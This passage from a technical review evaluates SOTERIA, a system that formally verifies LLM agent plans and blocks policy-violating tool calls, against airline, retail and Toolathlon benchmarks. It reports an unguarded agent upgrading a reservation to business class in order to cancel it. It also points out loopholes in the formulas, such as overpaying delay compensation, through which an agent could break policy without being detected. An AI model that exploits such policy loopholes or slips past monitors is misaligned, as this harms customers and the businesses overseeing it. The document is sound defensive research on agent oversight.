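| State | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| `LOOKUP` | Get the reservation | `CHECK_AGE` |
| `CHECK_AGE` | Compute the hours since booking | `CHECK_RULES` |
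| `CHECK_RULES` | None | `DO_CANCEL` if the result is at most 24, otherwise `NOT_PERMITTED` |
| `DO_CANCEL` | Cancel the reservation | `DONE` |

The plan checks the time limit but not whether the customer has already flown. The cancellation tool would not catch the omission, because it does not enforce the policy.

The planner writes plans in a small language that resembles Python. When a step needs judgement, such as choosing between flights, the plan can give it to an LLM with a condition on the answer, for instance that every chosen flight has enough seats. The verifier assumes that the condition holds, and the software tests it during the run. Plans cannot return to an earlier state, so they cannot express a procedure such as "keep calling until the customer answers".

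### Contracts and dead ends

The software turns each plan into logical conditions for Dafny, a programming language with an automatic verifier. Every tool has a contract with a precondition on its arguments and a postcondition on its result. For each state *s*, the software builds a formula $\Sigma(s)$ that describes everything known about the plan's variables at that point. At `CHECK_RULES`, this formula combines the postconditions of the reservation lookup and the time calculation. At `DO_CANCEL`, it also includes the condition that the result was at most 24.

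Dafny first has to prove that every call meets its tool's precondition. For a call to tool *a* with arguments *v* under branch condition *g*, this means

$$\Sigma(s)\wedge g\Rightarrow P_a(v).$$

A plan that makes the order's two swaps as separate changes would fail this check if the contract states that the first change ends the order's pending status and that the second requires the order to be pending.

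The verifier also looks for dead ends. Every state before the end must be reachable, and at least one of its branch conditions must always hold:

$$\Sigma(s)\Rightarrow g_1\vee\dots\vee g_n.$$

In the cancellation plan, the conditions "at most 24" and "more than 24" cover every case. If the planner had written "less than 24" for the first branch, a booking made exactly 24 hours ago would fit neither, and the verifier would reject the plan. It would reject a plan that copied the procurement manual's gap at exactly seven days for the same reason.

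### The ghost record of calls

The last check covers the policy rules. Many of these, like the rule about flown segments, concern the order of calls. The formula $\Sigma(s)$ describes the current values of the variables, but not which calls produced them or when.

The software therefore adds a ghost record, which exists only during verification. It contains a step counter and, for each tool that the policy formulas mention, a log of the step, arguments and result of every call. Dafny then has to prove each policy formula at every final state, including refusals, for all the paths that lead there. These are the logs for RES123:

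| Path through the plan | Log of flown checks | Log of cancellations | Flown rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan, recent booking | Empty | Step 2 | Violated |
| Original plan, older booking | Empty | Empty | Holds |
| Repaired plan, recent booking, nothing flown | Step 1, no segment flown | Step 3 | Holds |

Dafny rejects the original plan because one of its paths breaks the rule. The repaired plan must check whether the customer has already flown and cancel only if they have not. If the plan includes the check but does not branch on the result, Dafny will still reject it, because the agent would cancel even when the customer has flown.

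The ghost record also includes the provenance map, which links refund amounts to reservation lookups. The map records only the name of the tool that produced a value, so it does not distinguish two calls to the same tool. A plan could therefore look up two reservations and refund the first with an amount calculated from the second. This plan would satisfy the refund rule, because the amount comes from a lookup and the plan did look up the refunded reservation. The 24 airline formulas in the experiments do not use provenance, so this gap did not affect the airline results.

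None of the three checks requires a plan to do what the customer wants. A plan that immediately refuses every request makes no forbidden call and reaches a final state, so it could pass all three.

### Repairs and reusable sub-plans

If a check fails, the planner receives the error with advice on how to fix it and tries again, up to eight times. If no version passes every check, the software uses the one that came closest and warns the agent about the rules that Dafny could not prove.

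Long plans give the planner more chances to make a mistake. To reduce this risk, He et al. prepared verified sub-plans for standard procedures, such as cancelling a reservation or issuing a refund. A larger plan can call these sub-plans like tools, and each sub-plan has its own contract. When a customer asks for a cancellation and a refund, the planner only has to connect the two sub-plans, and the verifier relies on their contracts without examining their steps.

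On the airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, sub-plans reduced the median plan from 11 states to 8. The planner produced a fully verified plan in 65 of 68 planning turns, compared with 38 of 60 without sub-plans. It succeeded on the first attempt in 48.5% of turns, up from 23.3%. Most of the remaining failures were syntax errors, which are easier to fix than a plan that breaks the policy.

In a conversation, the planner writes a new plan at each turn, so each plan covers only what the customer has asked for so far. If the customer mentions the lamp only after the agent has swapped the keyboard, verification comes too late. The agent needed to ask about other changes before making the first one.

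### Carrying out the plan

The agent sees the plan as a list of remaining steps, which gets shorter as results arrive. For instance, if the booking turns out to be 26 hours old, the branch leading to cancellation disappears. The agent can still call any tool, so a runtime guard called SpecMonitor tests each proposed call against the policy formulas and blocks violations. If a call is blocked, the agent can consult the plan for an alternative.

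*SOTERIA* also has a strict mode, which allows only the calls that come next in the plan. This would block some harmless calls. For example, if the customer also asks about a second reservation, the agent cannot look it up unless the plan includes that step.

Rules that require an action depend more on the agent following its plan. For example, one rule for office tasks requires the agent to read a file back after writing it. The verifier can confirm that every successful path through the plan includes this step, but the monitor can't check for a missing read until the task ends.

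### Results on 207 tasks

He et al. tested *SOTERIA* on 50 airline tasks and 114 retail tasks from τ²-bench. They also used 43 of the 108 tasks in Toolathlon, a benchmark of long computer tasks, choosing those that involve files, documents and the command line. A run succeeds only if the agent completes the task without breaking any of the formal rules.

The baselines were an unguarded agent, AgentSpec, NeMo Guardrails (which has an LLM judge each call), and Agent Behavioral Contracts (which checks conditions during the run). Each cell below gives three percentages: tasks the unguarded agent completed regardless of violations, the highest baseline success rate, and *SOTERIA*'s success rate.

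| Model | Airline | Retail | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 48.0 / 50.0 / 60.0 | 27.2 / 20.2 / 35.1 | 11.6 / 2.3 / 11.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.0 / 36.0 / 62.0 | 37.7 / 38.6 / 45.6 | 14.0 / 2.3 / 16.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.0 / 30.0 / 70.0 | 38.6 / 31.6 / 56.1 | 16.3 / 4.7 / 9.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64.0 / 56.0 / 88.0 | 53.5 / 46.5 / 90.4 | 30.2 / 11.6 / 18.6 |

*SOTERIA* had the highest success rate for every model and benchmark, and its runs had no recorded violations. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 reached 88.0% on the airline tasks, compared with 56.0% for the best baseline.

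The benchmarks' own graders compute the completion rates without using *SOTERIA*'s formulas, so these rates are a useful cross-check. They also improved for every model on airline and retail tasks. The plan may have helped mainly by telling the agent when to act. On the retail tasks that required changing data, the unguarded Opus 4.6 made the expected call only 57% of the time, and it handed 23 of these tasks to a human. All models with adjustable reasoning effort ran at a low setting, which may have understated the unguarded agents' ability.

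The Toolathlon results are much weaker. Agents using *SOTERIA* completed only 4 to 8 of the 43 tasks (9.3% to 18.6%). Opus 4.6 completed 13 tasks without a guard and 8 with *SOTERIA*, while Haiku 4.5 went from 7 to 4. He and colleagues conclude that safety and utility need not be traded off, but these two models completed fewer tasks with the guard. Whether the loss is worthwhile depends on the rules. Some forbid destructive commands, while others only require good habits, such as listing a folder before writing to it.

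Planning also made airline tasks more expensive. The average cost per task rose from $0.32 without a guard to $0.80 with Opus 4.6, and from about 3 cents to 12.5 cents with GPT-5.4-mini. On Toolathlon, where the agent needs only one plan per task, *SOTERIA* was cheaper than the unguarded agent for all four models. Some of the saving may have come from doing less work, since with Gemini, *SOTERIA* wrote 62 files and the unguarded agent wrote 281.

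The main results come from one attempt per task. He and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4-mini five times on the airline tasks, with three planning retries instead of eight. Across those runs, *SOTERIA* averaged 50.8% success and AgentSpec 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. The 10-point lead in the single run may therefore be partly due to chance, although having fewer retries could also explain why the lead was smaller in the repeated runs.

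### What each part contributes

He and colleagues added *SOTERIA*'s components one at a time on the airline tasks. The table gives success and compliance, which is the share of tasks without a violation. The top row comes from the main experiment:

| Configuration | GPT-5.4-mini: success / compliance | Gemini 3 Flash: success / compliance |
|---|---|---|
| No plan and no guard | 34% / 64% | 28% / 58% |
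| Unverified plan | 44% / 74% | 32% / 54% |
| Plan with verification | 46% / 80% | 32% / 56% |
| Sub-plans added | 50% / 80% | 38% / 58% |
| Runtime monitor added | 60% / 100% | 62% / 100% |

Verification raised compliance by three tasks out of 50 for GPT-5.4-mini and by one for Gemini. The monitor accounts for most of the improvement. With sub-plans but no monitor, GPT-5.4-mini still committed 12 violations, even though nearly all of its plans passed verification in the separate test of sub-plans. This is probably because the agent does not always follow its plan, and the proof covers only runs in which it does.

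The experiment did not test the monitor without a plan, so it cannot show how much a verified plan adds to a good guard. The closest comparison is AgentSpec, which used the same rules translated into its own format. With AgentSpec, GPT-5.4-mini reached 50% success and 84% compliance. A guard that enforced every rule would have reached full compliance, so the translation probably lost some rules.

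### Testing the claim of zero violations

*SOTERIA* reports zero violations, but this is weak evidence that its agents followed the written policies. The monitor blocks calls that break a formula, and the evaluation counts violations of the same formulas. If a policy rule is mistranslated into a formula, an agent can break the written rule without the monitor blocking the call or the evaluation counting a violation.

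As printed, *SOTERIA*'s formulas can miss violations of the airline policy in *τ-bench*. Under that policy, a customer who qualifies can receive $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight and $50 per passenger for a delayed one. One formula requires the amount to be either $100 or $50 per passenger, and another requires the flight to be cancelled or delayed, but no formula links the amount to the reason. An agent could therefore pay $100 per passenger for a delay without a recorded violation. The cancellation formula also omits the insurance condition, which can hide other violations.

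The formulas also permit a workaround that He and colleagues themselves describe as a violation. In one run, an unguarded agent upgraded a reservation to business class in order to cancel it. The formulas allow upgrades, and they allow cancellation if an earlier lookup showed business class, so an agent under *SOTERIA* could do the same by looking up the reservation again after the upgrade. It is unclear whether the policy forbids this. Cao lists as an open question whether a "business flight" must have been booked in business class or can become one through an upgrade.

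Other formulas may be too strict. For example, the agent must call a particular tool to check for flown segments before a cancellation. An agent that correctly worked out from the reservation whether any segments had been flown would still be counted as violating the formula, so some of the baselines' violations may be harmless. A better test would have people who did not write the formulas judge the runs against the policy text.

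The proofs also hold only if the tool contracts are true. *SOTERIA* compares each result with the tool's postcondition and stops the run if they don't match, but this comparison cannot detect outdated data, such as a record of flown flights that doesn't yet include this morning's departure.

### Two earlier plan verifiers

*VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4 to plan everyday tasks, such as a week's appointments or a dinner party. An LLM turns the user's request into rules written as LTL formulas, then translates them back into ordinary language for the user to approve or correct. The user can also mark some rules as flexible. The model checker PRISM then tests the plan against the rules, and GPT-4 gets up to three attempts to produce one that passes. Unlike *SOTERIA*'s plans, *VeriPlan*'s are fixed sequences without branches, and no guard supervises their execution.

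In a study by Lee and colleagues, 12 participants rated the full system as better and more useful than GPT-4 alone, but the study did not measure whether the plans were correct. User approval can catch misunderstandings only if they are visible in the ordinary-language version. In one printed example, the ordinary-language sentence correctly requires everyone to reach the counselling room, but the formula names only the first person. This may be a misprint, but a user could not have noticed it by reading the sentence.

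In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues, 2025), an LLM translates the goal of each natural-language plan into linear temporal logic (LTL) and the plan itself into a Kripke structure, a diagram of states labelled with the facts that hold in them. The model checker NuSMV then determines whether the plan reaches the goal.

On a simplified planning benchmark, GPT-5 had an F1 score of 96.3% with this method and 99.65% when it judged the plans directly. The formal method gave no usable answer in 6.9% of cases, which the scores exclude. Counting those cases as errors would lower its accuracy from 95.9% to about 89%. Some translated plans passed verification without fully reflecting the original plan's intent. *SOTERIA* avoids this translation because its planner writes plans directly in a formal language. After people review its policy formulas, the same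 formulas apply to every task in the domain.
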